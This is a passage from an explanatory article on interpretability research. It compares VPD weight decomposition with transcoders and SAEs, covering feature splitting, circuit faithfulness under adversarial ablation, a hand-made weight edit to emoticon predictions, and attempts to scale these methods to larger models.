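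VPD also showed little sign of feature splitting. When the researchers raised the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all their available latents. The researchers also measured the share of parts in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a large one, counting a cosine above 0.5 as a match. The share was 57 percent for per-layer transcoders and 2.7 percent for VPD. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first because VPD's directions match poorly between runs anyway, which by itself lowers the share with multiple matches.

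### Six subcomponents or 150?

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserves this prediction. Six were enough when they removed everything outside the set. Four of them pass the information that a princess is female on to the next token through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. With only these six, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

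The explanation is incomplete. The six subcomponents could produce "her" but could not suppress the circuits that favour other words, so the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005 when an adversary chose which of the removed subcomponents to restore. A search that allowed for such ablations kept 150 subcomponents, and the two pathways were still the strongest among them. Even with this larger set, the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443.

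Another test used the unfinished expression "< u , v", after which the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP subcomponents lowered this to 0.046, and the model shifted its predictions toward other closing marks. It still seemed to represent that a bracket was open, but no longer which kind. For this expression, the simple search kept 14 subcomponents and the adversarial search kept 158.

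These results cast doubt on other small circuits, including those built from SAE latents. The usual faithfulness score fixes everything outside a circuit at one set of values, so it can't show whether other values would break the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem affects much of the research on finding circuits.

The edges in their own graphs are less secure than the read-out values. The weight of an edge from subcomponent c′ to subcomponent c is

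(∂a_c / ∂a_c′) · a_c′ · g_c′

where a_c and a_c′ are the two read-out values and the derivative covers only direct paths. Like the edges between SAE latents, it holds for one input and can be wrong for large changes. The researchers also stress that nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph alone, because it records how strongly one node influenced another but not the function that connects them.

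### An edit by hand

If V_c is what a subcomponent reads, replacing U_c should change the model's behavior exactly where that subcomponent matters. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a subcomponent that matters on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on colons elsewhere. They kept V_c and pointed U_c along the direction that promotes the letter "o", reversing its sign because the read-out value is negative on emoticons, so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

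The edit worked, with some side effects. As a baseline, the researchers trained small low-rank changes to the same weight matrix. Training on 947 examples caused less disruption than the hand edit, both near emoticons and across the whole dataset. Training on ten examples caused less disruption only near emoticons. The researchers picked this task because a few subcomponents seemed devoted to it, so the result shows that such an edit is possible, but not that it would usually work.

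### Larger models

VPD's results come from a very small model, and the first tests on larger ones were discouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models. They then gave a language model five texts, four of which activated the same subcomponent, and asked it to pick out the other one. Guessing would score 0.20. VPD scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Better tuning might help, since Bushnaq and colleagues say that several of VPD's settings usually need extensive adjustment for each new model.

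At least one method of splitting weights can be applied to large models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports results on models up to Qwen3.5-27B. It factors each matrix into units with sparse incoming and outgoing connections, and its circuits offer a better trade-off between size and accuracy than those from learned sparse replacements. But the method aims for sparse connections rather than for finding the parts that matter on each input, and Cao and colleagues consider its units hard to interpret.

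Their own method combines a dictionary with a weight decomposition. It approximates a matrix's output as

W x ≈ Σ_c g_c ⟨v_c, x⟩ u_c

where g_c is 1 or 0. An SAE trained at the same time supplies these switches, so each weight component is on exactly when its partner latent is active. The training loss compares the two sides of this equation directly instead of waiting for an effect on the model's final output. The components scored between 0.57 and 0.68 on the odd-one-out test. In GPT-2 small, some of them matched known steps in the task with Mary and John, and removing one matched pair from the weights strongly weakened the attention pattern it was supposed to produce.

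A transcoder is a special case of this formula. Ignoring its bias, a latent with encoder row b and decoder direction d contributes ReLU(⟨b, x⟩) d. This equals ⟨b, x⟩ d when the inner product is positive and zero otherwise, so b is the direction the latent reads and also determines whether the latent is active. The new method separates these two roles, so a component can read a different direction from the one that determines whether it is active.

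The shared formula leaves out two requirements that made VPD promising for the animals. Cao and colleagues stopped requiring the components to sum to the weights and to survive ablation in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Without them, a bear component can again write the outputs for size and furriness while the size component stays off. The scores wouldn't detect this, because they measure whether a component responds to similar texts and whether editing it affects the intended latents of another SAE, whose coefficients may also differ from the values the circuits read.
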